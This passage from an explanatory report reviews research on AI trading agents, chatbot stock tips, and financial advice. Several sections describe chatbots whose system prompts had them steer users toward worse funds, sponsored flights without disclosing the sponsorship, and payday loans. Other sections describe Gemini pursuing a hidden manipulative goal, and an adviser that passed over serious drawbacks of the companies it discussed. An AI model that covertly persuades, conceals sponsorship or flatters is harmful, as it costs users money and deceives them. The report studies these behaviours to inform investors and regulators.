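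When models can't have memorized the test period, how much of their apparent skill remains depends on the task. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models trained only on text from before the test with similar models also trained on later text. Without the later text, the daily return from news scores was 28.3 basis points instead of 33.0 for one pair of models, and 29.6 instead of 32.7 for another. The drop was proportionally larger for a third pair, from 9.7 to 5.9.

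Trading agents, programs that ask a model what to buy and then place the orders, fared much worse. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five published agents on GPT-4o in two periods when the market rose by about 13%, one before GPT-4o's training ended and one after. The agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. Even the remaining returns may not reflect skill, since almost anyone holding shares made money in that market.

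The difference between these results makes some sense, because judging whether a headline is good news takes little memory, while an agent that picks shares for months benefits a lot from knowing which companies' shares later rose sharply. The periods in *Profit Mirage* also differed in ways other than how much the model remembered about them, so the drop is only a rough measure of the bias.

Even without a language model, a backtest with careless timing can trade on news before it was published. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule that bought shares after good earnings news and shorted them after bad. When the test matched headlines to prices by date, it treated a headline from 4:05 p.m. as known at the 4 p.m. close, and the rule earned 32 basis points per trade. When the test used the correct times and traded from the next opening, the rule lost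 6.7 basis points per trade. Anyone shown a profitable backtest should first ask how it timed the news, because this mistake is easy to make and the false profit is believable.

### Live tests in 2025 and 2026

The safest test uses trading days after the model's training ended. Several teams have run such tests, mostly with simulated money at real prices.

*Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the strongest models, but over one of the shortest periods, from 1 to 9 October 2026. The researchers gave 50 simulated accounts of $100,000 to each of four models: GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6. The 200 accounts together gained 0.62%, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 index of large US companies gained 1.86%. Only 35 accounts beat the fund. Many held the same semiconductor shares and lost about $112,000 on them in total.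 GPT-6.1 Sol came closest to the index, mainly because its accounts kept 82% of their money in the index fund.

Seven trading days is far too short to judge a model's trading. Wang's test was longer and covered most of 2026. It replayed the market from 2 January to 11 November to six small and mid-sized models, showing them each headline only after its publication time. Three of the models had training text that ran into this period, so they could have already seen some of the outcomes, but Wang hid company names and dates. The models chose among 56 large US companies once a week and paid at least 5 basis points per trade. Their average returns ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%, while an S&P 500 fund returned 12.1%.

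The models lagged partly because they kept only 57% of their money in shares. An investor who put 57% into the index fund and the rest in cash would have made about 7% plus interest, as much as most of the models did, without trading. The models' choice of shares added nothing measurable, since on average their trades did about as well as buying or selling a random company in the same sector on the same day.

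Wang removed the news headlines from two models' inputs, then gave the models headlines about the wrong companies. Neither change clearly reduced their returns, which suggests that the news hadn't helped.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test with real money. An open-weight Qwen model traded memecoins, which are joke cryptocurrencies, in 3,505 user-funded accounts for 21 days in February and March 2026. The median account lost about half its value, and 16.2% made a profit. Each swap of one coin for another cost 2.3%, so fees alone would halve an account after 30 swaps of its full balance. The study did not compare the accounts with those of people trading the same coins, so the losses may be due more to memecoins and fees than to the model.

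A second group of agents, mostly using simulated money, traded contracts tied to cryptocurrencies and other assets that summer. Over a week in August, 15% of them were in profit, compared with 53% of human traders on the same exchange. The researchers drew those human traders from a leaderboard, which may overstate how well human traders typically do. But the agents' risk-taking looks bad regardless of how the humans did. Their typical position was five times the money behind it, whether the market was calm or volatile. Only 3.2% of positions were forcibly closed, but those closures accounted for 74% of gross losses.

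### Why a few good months prove little

Riskier portfolios tend to gain more in a rising market. *Inside the Trading Loop* (2026) describes a simulated account that gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, when an S&P 500 fund gained 14.4%. But the account fell as much as 26.8% from its peak, compared with 6.3% for the fund, and had a lower Sharpe ratio. The language model also did not produce the gain, because a fixed fallback rule had made the trades.

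A model's results can reverse as soon as the market does. *NextFund* (2026) tested eight models live. The best one gained 9.76% on Chinese shares in the first quarter of 2026, but all eight lost money in the second quarter.

Wang's replays of three different years show how much the verdict depends on the period:

| | 2020 (crash and rebound) | 2022 (falling market) | 2026 (rising market) |
|---|---|---|---|
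| Range of the six models | +0.9% to +25.4% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −0.6% to +8.1% |
| S&P 500 fund | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |
| Simple rule that buys rising shares | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |

Someone who saw only 2022 might conclude that the models are brilliant at avoiding losses. They lost less mainly because they held less in shares. In the 2020 crash, the same caution hurt them. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at the bottom and only 42% by the end of June, after most of the recovery. (The simple rule's 67.4% is flattering too, because the test used companies that are large today, so it left out many that later shrank.)

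Chance also affects the results. Two runs of the same model over the same period, differing only in a random setting, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. After adjusting for each run's risk, a single year's result was so noisy that only a lead of about 14 points would have been statistically significant, and none of Wang's 91 runs had a lead that large.

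Publicity favours chatbots whose picks did well by luck. Suppose 20 chatbots pick shares at random, and each has an even chance of beating the market in any quarter. The probability that at least one beats it four quarters in a row is over 70%, and that chatbot is the one people will hear about.

Other tests give little reason to trust a leaderboard. In the 50-day live experiment in *LiveTradeBench* (2025), models that did well in one market didn't necessarily do well in another. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that an agent's design affected its live results more than its underlying model did. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), which hid names and dates from models trading Chinese shares, traced most of their returns to the market and to common investment styles. Stock-picking added roughly nothing to one model's returns and reduced the others'.

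### Asking a chatbot for a stock tip

The news strategy requires a news feed and a program that places orders, and few people who ask ChatGPT what to buy have either. The drift that Lopez-Lira and Tang found lasted about two days. Short selling earned 26 of the strategy's 34 basis points a day. Someone who only bought the favoured shares would have made 8 basis points a day before trading costs, and lost 2 after paying 5 for each purchase and each sale.

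A study from Spain's securities regulator comes closer to what ordinary investors do. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index every month from April 2025 to January 2026. They simulated buying the top five and shorting the bottom five. Portfolios based on a simple question beat the index by an average of 0.35 percentage points a month. Each portfolio's monthly lead had a standard deviation of roughly 5 points, so an average lead this small over ten months is indistinguishable from luck.

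A detailed prompt that listed the financial measures to use and their weights raised the lead to 2.24 points a month. When the researchers also corrected the chatbots' mistakes, it rose to 3.04. Leads this large deserve suspicion, since 3.04 points a month would compound to over 40 points a year. The chatbots correctly predicted whether a company would do better or worse than the index 55.4% of the time with the simple question, 57.9% with the detailed prompt and 57.1% with corrections. Because accuracy barely changed, the extra profit probably came from a few extreme picks, where luck matters most. The study also didn't deduct trading costs from returns. Better prompts may well help, but ten months of results can't show that they help this much.

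The corrections are more convincing, because a wrong number can be recognised without years of returns. One chatbot assessed the travel technology firm Amadeus using the accounts of a different company, Amadeus Fire. Another calculated a score of 0.71 when the right answer was 0.56. Some treated a low share price relative to profits as a bad sign, when it may mean that the shares are cheap. The models improved during the study but were still making such errors in January 2026.

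Investors can't rely on a chatbot to express less confidence when its forecasts are less accurate. In *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 Turbo to forecast companies' profits from their press releases, using plain questions like those a non-expert might ask. Its forecasts were worse for releases published after its training data ended, but its stated confidence did not systematically fall.

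Hedge funds have better data and lower trading costs, so whether they gain from generative AI is a separate question. For other investors, the safest assumption is that a chatbot's stock pick is about as good as a large company chosen at random. Such a stock has roughly the same expected return as the market, so the harm comes from holding too much of it.

Suppose the pick moves with the market but also has its own volatility of 30% a year. For the investor with $20,000 and a risk aversion of 4, moving $2,000 from the index fund into that one company does about as much harm as a fee of $36 a year. Moving $12,000 does as much harm as a fee of about $1,300 a year. Models tend to recommend index funds when users don't ask for a stock pick, and this protects investors from the more expensive mistake of putting most of their money into one company.

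## Whose interest does the chatbot serve?

A chatbot that recommends an index fund has to choose a specific one, and the companies that sell these funds have a financial interest in its choice. Funds that track the same index hold much the same shares but can charge very different fees, and the investor gets nothing in return for a higher fee. If $10,000 grows by 6% a year before fees, it becomes about $55,800 after 30 years in a fund that charges 0.1% a year, but about $48,400 in one that charges 0.6%, which is $7,400 less.

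A chatbot may recommend an expensive fund even if the model behind it could easily work out that a cheaper one is better. Exam questions and fact-checks can't detect this because they test for knowledge, which the model already has.

### How advice gets tilted

The most direct way to make a chatbot favour certain products is to instruct it to do so in the system prompt, which users normally don't see. The model still has the same knowledge, but the instruction can change which facts it mentions, how favourably it describes each product and which one it recommends. This also happens outside the laboratory. A change to one platform's system prompt altered what its customers bought.

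Advertising gives providers a reason to write such instructions, but they can run ads without them. For example, a provider can show a labelled ad next to an answer that the model generated without any input about the advertiser.

Models can also favour some companies without anyone intending it. Training text mentions some companies far more often than others, which probably makes models more likely to name those companies in their answers. Disclosing sponsors or deleting instructions would not address this bias, because it involves neither.

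### Two fees, one better fund

To measure how far a tilted chatbot can mislead people, researchers need a choice with a right answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, built one from two funds that track the same index. Each fund takes a fixed commission from every contribution and a percentage of the balance at the end:

payout = (contribution − commission) × (1 − final charge) × market growth

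Suppose fund A charges a commission of 1 and a final charge of 9%, while fund B charges 3 and 3%. If the market stays flat, the payouts are:

| Contribution | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 × 0.91 = 17.29 | 17 × 0.97 = 16.49 |
| 50 | 49 × 0.91 = 44.59 | 47 × 0.97 = 45.59 |

Fund A is better for small contributions, because B's fixed commission takes more of them. The funds are equal when 0.91 × (*x* − 1) = 0.97 × (*x* − 3), which gives *x* = 2 ÷ 0.06, or about 33, and B is better for contributions above that.

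Market growth multiplies both payouts by the same number, so it can't change which is larger. A contribution of 50 becomes 89.18 in A and 91.18 in B if the market doubles, and about 22.30 and 22.80 if it halves. For someone contributing 50, A is a dominated product, meaning that it leaves the buyer worse off than B in every possible outcome, so no forecast or level of risk tolerance can justify choosing it.

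### The experiment

Greubel and colleagues used commissions of 2 and 6 instead of 1 and 3, which moved the switching point to about 67. They recruited participants through Prolific in April and May 2026 and gave each investor 100 units of play money in each of six periods. Every 400 units were worth £1. Investors first decided how much of each 100 to put into the index, with a minimum of 15. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each period the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. Investors saw the exact fees and chose a fund only after fixing their contribution.

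Some chose alone. Others first had to exchange messages with an adviser, whom the researchers had randomly assigned to promote one of the two funds:

- A neutral chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, knew the investor's contribution and both sets of fees. Investors didn't know that it had a fund to promote.
- A bank's chatbot used the same model, but the researchers presented it as belonging to the investor's bank. Another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund.
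- A human adviser earned the same £2.50 for a successful recommendation. Most advisers were ordinary participants, but a smaller group said they worked as financial advisers.

When the researchers simply asked GPT-5 mini which fund was better, it was right in 99% of 1,000 trials, so its bad advice in the experiment came from the instruction.

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. With advice, the share depended heavily on which fund the adviser was promoting:

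| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

The chatbots were clearly more persuasive than ordinary participants. Their advantage over professionals is less certain, because only 200 investors talked to a professional. The difference was weakly significant when advisers promoted the better fund and not significant when they promoted the worse one.

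Based on these figures, the neutral chatbot would have to promote the better fund more than about 55% of the time to help investors on average. If it promoted each fund half the time, about 61% of investors would choose correctly, slightly fewer than with no advice. A real seller may well promote the better fund less than 55% of the time, since the more expensive fund often earns the seller more.

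### Who was persuaded, and how

On their own, 87.7% of investors who contributed more than the switching point chose the right fund, compared with only 28.1% of those who contributed less. Large contributors had higher financial literacy on average, but much of the gap in accuracy probably comes from a rule of thumb. Most people in both groups chose the fund with the lower percentage charge, which happened to be the right one for large contributors.

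When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, only about 48% of the large contributors chose correctly. Greubel and colleagues doubt that financial literacy alone can protect investors from biased advice. Their doubt is reasonable, though people who had relied on a rule of thumb had no calculation of their own to check the chatbot's argument against.

Most investors sent only a few messages. Chatbots mentioned the fees in 91% of conversations and human advisers in 81%. GPT-5 mini also rated the transcripts for persuasiveness, giving chatbots an average of 6.2 out of 9 and human advisers 4.7. A model's ratings of its own writing are unreliable, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results.

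Investors' satisfaction gave little warning of bad advice. On a five-point scale, they rated the neutral chatbot 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

The main weakness of the experiment is that little money was at stake. Under the payoff formula, choosing the wrong fund cost an investor at most about 9 pence on average, and much less near the switching point. Many people would trust a chatbot's advice when only 9 pence was at stake, but still check it before moving a pension. But real fund fees also look small when people choose a fund, and grow large only over decades, so carelessness about small percentages is part of the real-world problem.

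### Sponsored products

The chatbot in the fund experiment had a definite assignment, but *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when they are left to choose. System prompts encouraged 23 models to favour certain airlines but did not require it. A customer then asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

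Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

Customers who seemed well off got the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time, compared with 49% for those who seemed poor. This is partly excusable, because an extra $200 matters less to a rich traveller. The same excuse wouldn't apply to most investment fees, because they rise with the amount invested.

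In another test, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Many models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, and when they did, they didn't mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so fact-checking these answers would have found nothing wrong.

A test closer to personal finance involved payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. The customer was in serious financial trouble, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote a payday lender if this would benefit the customer. Nine of the ten models recommended the lender at least 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, which shows that a model can refuse to promote a harmful product.

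Instructing models to put the customer first helped in many cases, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended the expensive flight even more often. Users may be able to protect themselves more reliably by adding a short request of their own. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the tests on twelve models and found that such a request removed the preference for sponsored products in every one. The exception was the harmful product, a loan that a desperate borrower may have nothing to compare with. An investor who tries this should ask for a comparison of costs rather than a table of ticker symbols.

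The effect on real choices can be large. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book to receive, after randomly marking a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. These are the shares who chose a sponsored book:

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
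| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| By a chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| By a chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly | 40.7% |

Position had little effect on how often people picked a sponsored book, compared with the roughly 20% expected if they had chosen at random. Persuasion had a big effect, but fewer than a quarter of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias. As in the fund experiment, though, people had little to lose from a bad choice.

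### Financial ads in chatbots

Chatbots now carry financial advertising, at least in the United States. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, let approved US companies advertise brokerages, financial planning, savings accounts, credit cards and personal loans in ChatGPT, case by case. OpenAI doesn't accept ads for debt settlement or alternative investments such as bullion, and financial ads outside the US need its special approval. OpenAI also keeps ads out of conversations in which someone reveals serious financial hardship, which should prevent the payday-loan scenario if its systems recognise such conversations reliably.

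The ads can appear below answers for users of ChatGPT's free and low-cost Go plans, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Google also shows ads around its AI Overviews and, in some markets, inside them. Many marketers are still holding off on advertising in ChatGPT, as Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* reports, so few investors may have seen a brokerage ad there yet.

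OpenAI requires ads to be clearly distinguishable from ChatGPT itself. A labelled ad below an answer is therefore closer to the sponsored books in a neutral list than to the persuasive chatbot. Sponsored books in that list hardly changed people's choices.

A newer format, "Sponsored Agents", is more worrying because it lets a user who clicks on an ad talk to a chatbot sponsored by the advertiser. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of the format in September. If brokers and fund companies can use this format, their customers will be in much the same position as the investors who talked to the bank's chatbot.

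The advertising rules are also changing quickly. In August, Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI did not allow ads for legal advice. By November, OpenAI allowed them from licensed US professionals.

An assistant embedded in a bank's or broker's service can have a conflict of interest even if it carries no ads, because the firm writes the assistant's system prompt and earns money from what customers buy. Regulated firms do have legal duties to manage such conflicts.

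### Steering people toward more or less risk

A chatbot that leads investors to take the wrong amount of risk can harm them more than one that recommends a slightly expensive fund, because holding far too much in shares can do as much harm as a fee of more than 1% a year.

Google DeepMind tested this kind of influence with Gemini 3 Pro in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told participants in the US, the UK and India that they were trying out an investment platform. Participants divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the US, between a stable fund and a risky one, aiming for the highest profit over five years. Some then talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving money toward one of the funds. Others read cards with analysts' arguments for one fund. Everyone then divided the money again and could stake a small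 real bonus on their strategy.

One version of Gemini had instructions to use manipulative techniques, and another not to deceive anyone. People who talked to either version were more likely than the card readers to move further toward the promoted fund, switch to it from the other fund, and stake their bonus. The manipulative version did better than the other version only at strengthening preferences people already had, so a ban on deception would have left most of the influence in place.

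The chatbot's influence didn't necessarily harm people, because neither fund was right for everyone. The researchers acknowledge that talking to a chatbot may also have helped people understand the funds better than reading cards did. They counted manipulative phrases only in conversations about public policy, so it's unclear how much manipulation the financial conversations contained.

### Favourites from training

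Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, tested whether models favour particular products without being instructed to. They wrote 16,200 requests for recommendations on shares, funds, cryptocurrencies, savings products and mixed portfolios, varying details such as the budget, time horizon and risk tolerance. They sent these to seven models, all now outdated, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

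Recommendations were concentrated in a few products. Their Gini index, which is 0 if every product receives the same amount and close to 1 if a few receive nearly everything, averaged about 0.93. The index would be 0.90 if five products out of 100 split 95% of the money equally and the other 95 split the rest equally. Apple and Microsoft shares were favourites across the models, and prompts designed to reduce the bias did not remove it.

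Good advice can also produce a high Gini index. A sensible adviser who recommended the same three cheap index funds to almost everyone would score close to 1. Apple and Microsoft are among the world's largest companies, so index funds hold a lot of their shares too. The results for individual shares are more troubling, because an investor who asks several chatbots for ideas may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation when it partly reflects similar training text.

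The prompts also demanded product names without any explanation, so this bias may matter less for investors who don't ask for specific products.

### Why one kind of disclosure worked

Disclosing the bank's conflict of interest, the usual remedy, made no detectable difference in the fund experiment. Investors who knew that the bank had an interest followed its chatbot about as closely as others followed the neutral one. The experiment could have missed a modest effect. When the chatbots promoted the worse fund, the results were consistent with disclosure saving up to 8 or 9 investors in every 100 from a bad choice. Some investors may also have been glad to give up a few pence so that another participant could earn £2.50, which would hide the effect of any suspicion.

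A different disclosure worked much better in an experiment on political persuasion, where revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions roughly halved its influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy, and measured how far each person's opinion moved on a 100-point scale. An "AI-generated" label had no effect, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI.

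| What people learned | Influence without the disclosure | Influence with it |
|---|---|---|
| A bank earns a bonus that depends on their choice of fund | 52.8-point gap | 54.8-point gap |
| The chatbot will promote some books, which carry a "Sponsored" label | 61.2% chose a sponsored book | 55.5% |
| The chatbot is an AI | 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| The position the chatbot will argue for, its method, and its instruction to hide its aim | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |

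Of these differences, only the last is statistically significant.

The bank disclosure gave investors a reason to be suspicious, but it didn't identify which fund paid the bonus or disclose that the chatbot had instructions to promote it. An investor who was told to "choose fund A" couldn't tell whether this was honest help or a sales pitch. In the political experiment, people knew which side the chatbot would argue for, so they could discount its arguments.

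Knowing which way the chatbot was pushing can't be the whole explanation, because the "Sponsored" labels also showed which books it was promoting. But the labels didn't show how it would argue or that it might hide its aim. The political disclosure included all three pieces of information, so the study can't separate their effects.

The type of decision probably also matters. Most people already have some opinion about a government policy, but few have one about an unfamiliar book or a pair of fund fees. An investor who learns that a chatbot favours fund A still has to work out whether A is worse. None of these experiments tested full disclosure of the chatbot's aim and instructions in an investment decision, so the political result may not apply there.

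A disclosure that reduces a chatbot's influence also weakens its good advice. If a disclosure halved the neutral chatbot's influence in the fund experiment, the share of participants choosing the better fund would rise from 34% to about 49% when the chatbot promoted the worse fund, but fall from 87% to about 75% when it promoted the better one. The net improvement would be about one percentage point if the chatbot promoted each fund equally often, and much larger if it usually promoted the worse one.

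Herweg argues in the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) that the goals a provider builds into a chatbot, and the economic interests behind them, are what matter. Herweg, Greubel and Guhling propose a check that doesn't rely on investors being suspicious. A firm should not recommend a product if an equivalent one never pays the client less and sometimes pays more, unless the firm documents a reason specific to that client. The check would be fairly easy to automate for two funds that track the same index, but it wouldn't stop a chatbot from pushing people toward too much risk, because a risky fund will beat a stable one in some outcomes and lose to it in others.

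## Do people follow the advice, and do they learn from it?

In the fund experiment, about two thirds of investors followed the chatbot's advice even when it promoted the worse fund. People can follow advice without being able to judge it or learning anything from it.

### Trusting, following and understanding

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. They ask people to rate statements such as "I feel content about relying on this advisor for my decisions" or to choose between advisers, but the answers don't commit them to moving any money.

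To measure whether people follow advice, researchers can record a decision before and after it:

fraction followed = (final choice − first choice) ÷ (recommendation − first choice)

If an investor with 60% in shares is advised to hold 40% and moves to 50%, they have followed half of the advice. People also change their minds on their own, so a good experiment includes a group that gets no advice, or advice from someone else.

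The best way to test understanding is to ask people questions with known answers before the advice and again some weeks later, without the adviser's help. Asking how strongly they believe a false statement is easier but less informative, since people may drop a false belief only because a confident adviser told them to.

Even people who trust a chatbot completely may never sell the shares it warned them about. Others may move their pension into an index fund because a chatbot recommended it, without understanding why. They may do well until the market falls by 30% and they have to decide whether to sell. The lifetime simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues models neither case, because its simulated people follow every recommendation exactly.

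### Can people tell good advice from bad?

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 64 people recruited at a university, 60 of whom provided usable data. The adviser ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, weak by current standards.

Each participant read a story of 150 to 200 words about an invented investor and played that person instead of discussing their own money. One investor, for example, wanted steady returns from established companies that pay regular dividends. Every story implied three investment preferences. The adviser asked questions until it had enough information, which typically took about five minutes. The participant then discussed four companies with it, one at a time, and ranked them. A financial expert had already scored each company by how many of the investor's preferences it met, so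 there was a correct ranking.

On average the adviser identified 70% of the preferences, compared with 85% for a human expert who had the same instructions and 50% for guessing. For two of the three investors the adviser did about as well as the expert. For the third, who liked risk and looked for undervalued companies, it identified only 53%, compared with the expert's 89%. The expert interviewed only three participants per investor, too few for small gaps to be meaningful, but the gap for the third investor is 36 percentage points.

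Some of the errors arose because participants confused growth stocks (companies that investors expect to expand quickly) with value stocks (companies whose shares look cheap). The model caused others by making up preferences when the answers were vague or contradictory. One participant was interested in companies that sell non-essential goods but also wanted companies that hold up well in recessions. People cut back on non-essential goods in recessions, so a good adviser would have pointed out the conflict.

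Takayanagi and colleagues measured the effect on decisions by correlating each participant's ranking with the expert's. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 on average for random rankings. With four companies, it is 0.8 if the rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbours.

| Adviser | All participants | Adviser identified most preferences | Adviser missed most preferences |
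|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the investor | 0.11 | | |
| Used the preferences | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Used the preferences, extroverted | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Used the preferences, conscientious | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

The advice helped when the adviser assessed the investor correctly. Participants whose adviser assessed them incorrectly did worse than those whose adviser had no information about them. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that the adviser actively directed the incorrectly assessed participants to the wrong companies.

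That may be part of the explanation, but the numbers are small. In the second row, the adviser missed most of the preferences in only about a quarter of the sessions, or seven or eight people. Those people may also have misunderstood the story. Someone who mixes up growth and value stocks will describe the investor wrongly and then rank the companies wrongly, whatever the adviser tells them.

More troubling, participants rated the adviser that used their preferences 5.7 out of 7 for understanding their needs, and the one that knew nothing about them 5.8. The difference between the two advisers' ratings was statistically significant on only one of seven questions, which was about providing financial knowledge.

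### Why people liked the cheerful adviser

The last two rows of the table come from a separate group of participants, who each tried two advisers with different personalities. The researchers had told one to be extroverted, agreeable and open but low in conscientiousness, and the other to be the opposite. Participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again (5.5 against 4.9 out of 7). Among people whose preferences both advisers had correctly identified, the extroverted one also scored higher for emotional trust (5.2 against 4.7). The two got the same score for competence.

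The extroverted adviser used more positive words and fewer negative or uncertain ones. Several participants described it as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the conscientious one as analytical but less confident. The researchers read the conversations and found that the extroverted adviser focused on a company's attractions and passed over serious drawbacks. An adviser who mentions drawbacks is bound to sound less sure, and participants seem to have seen that as a fault.

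The evidence that the extroverted adviser gave worse advice is weak. Random rankings of four companies have a standard deviation of about 0.58, so with 31 people, a gap of 0.14 between two averages is only about one standard error. The safer conclusion is that people preferred an adviser that was no better and may have been worse.

### Following an AI and following a person

People's choice of adviser is a poor guide to whose advice they will follow. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, Merkle (2025) ran three experiments with a total of 1,176 participants, with real payments that depended on their decisions. Participants received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. In all three experiments, they followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. Yet in an experiment that let people choose their adviser, a majority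 chose the professional.

Merkle's explanation is that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. This fits HSBC's survey of wealthy investors, in which far more named professionals than AI as the main influence on their last decision. Some of those investors might follow a chatbot more closely than they expect to.

ChatGPT's advantage shrank when participants saw how their investments were doing along the way, because the results distracted them from the quality of the recommendation. Short-term results are mostly luck, so they are a bad basis for judging the advice.

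A field experiment in Germany seems to contradict Merkle. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large savings bank that was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. A machine learning model built for that purpose, not a chatbot, first produced advice on the loans. Bankers then saw this advice and made the final recommendations. They changed many of the model's recommendations, but the average quality stayed about the same.

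The researchers then approached customers visiting the bank's branches and gave them money to invest. Each customer made an initial decision, received one of three kinds of advice at random, and made a final decision:

- advice from the AI alone
- advice from a banker working with the AI
- the same banker-and-AI advice, presented as coming from a human

Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had been involved, especially for riskier loans. It made no significant difference whether they knew that the banker had used AI. If they had believed that a banker and an AI together give better advice than either alone, those who knew should have followed the advice more closely than those who didn't. In a follow-up experiment online, people felt more comfortable relying on advice endorsed by a person, which suggests that emotional trust explains the banker's effect.

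The comfort left customers financially better off because it led them to follow good advice more closely. It would presumably make people follow a banker's bad advice more closely too, and the bankers in this experiment had not improved the advice on average.

The two studies are compatible if people respond to both who gives the advice and how it is written. Merkle's participants saw recommendations from ChatGPT, which writes fluently and explains its recommendations well. The bank's model lacked this advantage, and its human competitor was a banker at the customers' own bank. The chatbots in the fund experiment, which also wrote to investors directly, had a similar advantage over ordinary people. General claims that people distrust AI advice, or prefer it, probably don't apply across settings.

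### Acting on help with real money

*Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026), a study outside investing, tested whether people will do something tedious because a chatbot helped them, which experiments with play money or a small endowment can't show. The participants were American homeowners who could appeal against their property tax assessment. The researchers gave some of them access to a chatbot, and 78% of those started a conversation. Access raised the share who filed an appeal without paying an agent from 41.4% to 50.5%.

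If the chatbot affected only the people who used it, the increase among users was about 11.7 points (9.1 ÷ 0.78). That is a substantial effect on a real decision, though roughly seven in eight users did what they would have done anyway. Transcripts and click records suggest that the chatbot mostly helped people weigh information they already had and act on it.

Selling a badly chosen fund may be harder than filing an appeal, because it can mean admitting a mistake or taking a loss. Measuring what share of investment recommendations people carry out in their own accounts requires trading records.

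### Changing plans without learning

Someone who expects prices to rise quickly has a reason to buy a car now instead of next year, unless their savings earn enough interest to keep up with prices. But households' spending responds only weakly to the inflation they expect. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) suggest in *What Would Jeeves Do?* that many people don't know what to do with a forecast even when they believe it.

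In July 2026, researchers surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly divided them into four groups. One group learned the past rate of inflation. Another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third got both, and the fourth got neither. This design separates the effect of a new forecast from the effect of advice about how to respond to it.

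People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended cutting back. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. But it barely changed their understanding of economic concepts, their explanations for inflation or how uncertain they were about it.

So the conversations changed people's behaviour, but people learned very little from them. Whether the change helped depends on the household. Cutting back makes sense for someone who is running out of money each month, but someone who has cash in a low-interest account and needs a new boiler anyway has reason to buy it sooner when prices are rising.

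People may still be able to learn from such conversations. These lasted five minutes at most, and a person who asks how to get through the month wants a plan rather than a lesson. Explanations can work when the aim is to teach. In an experiment without AI, McMahon, Rholes and Rickards (2026, *Teach, don't give?*) explained economic mechanisms to consumers, whose predictions then became more like those of experts, even months later.

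### Correcting a false belief

The best evidence that chatbots can change financial beliefs comes from three studies in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026). The studies were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plan before collecting the data. American adults in full-time work rated their agreement with ten statements on a scale from −100 to 100, without knowing that all ten were common misconceptions. The statements were about diversification, the costs of financial products, and predicting markets from past performance.

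Each person then saw the statement they had agreed with most and wrote why they found it convincing. In the basic version, this explanation began a conversation with GPT-4o, an older model. The researchers had told the model to act as a finance expert and correct the misconception, and had given it finance professors' reasoning about that misconception. Afterwards the person rated the same statement again.

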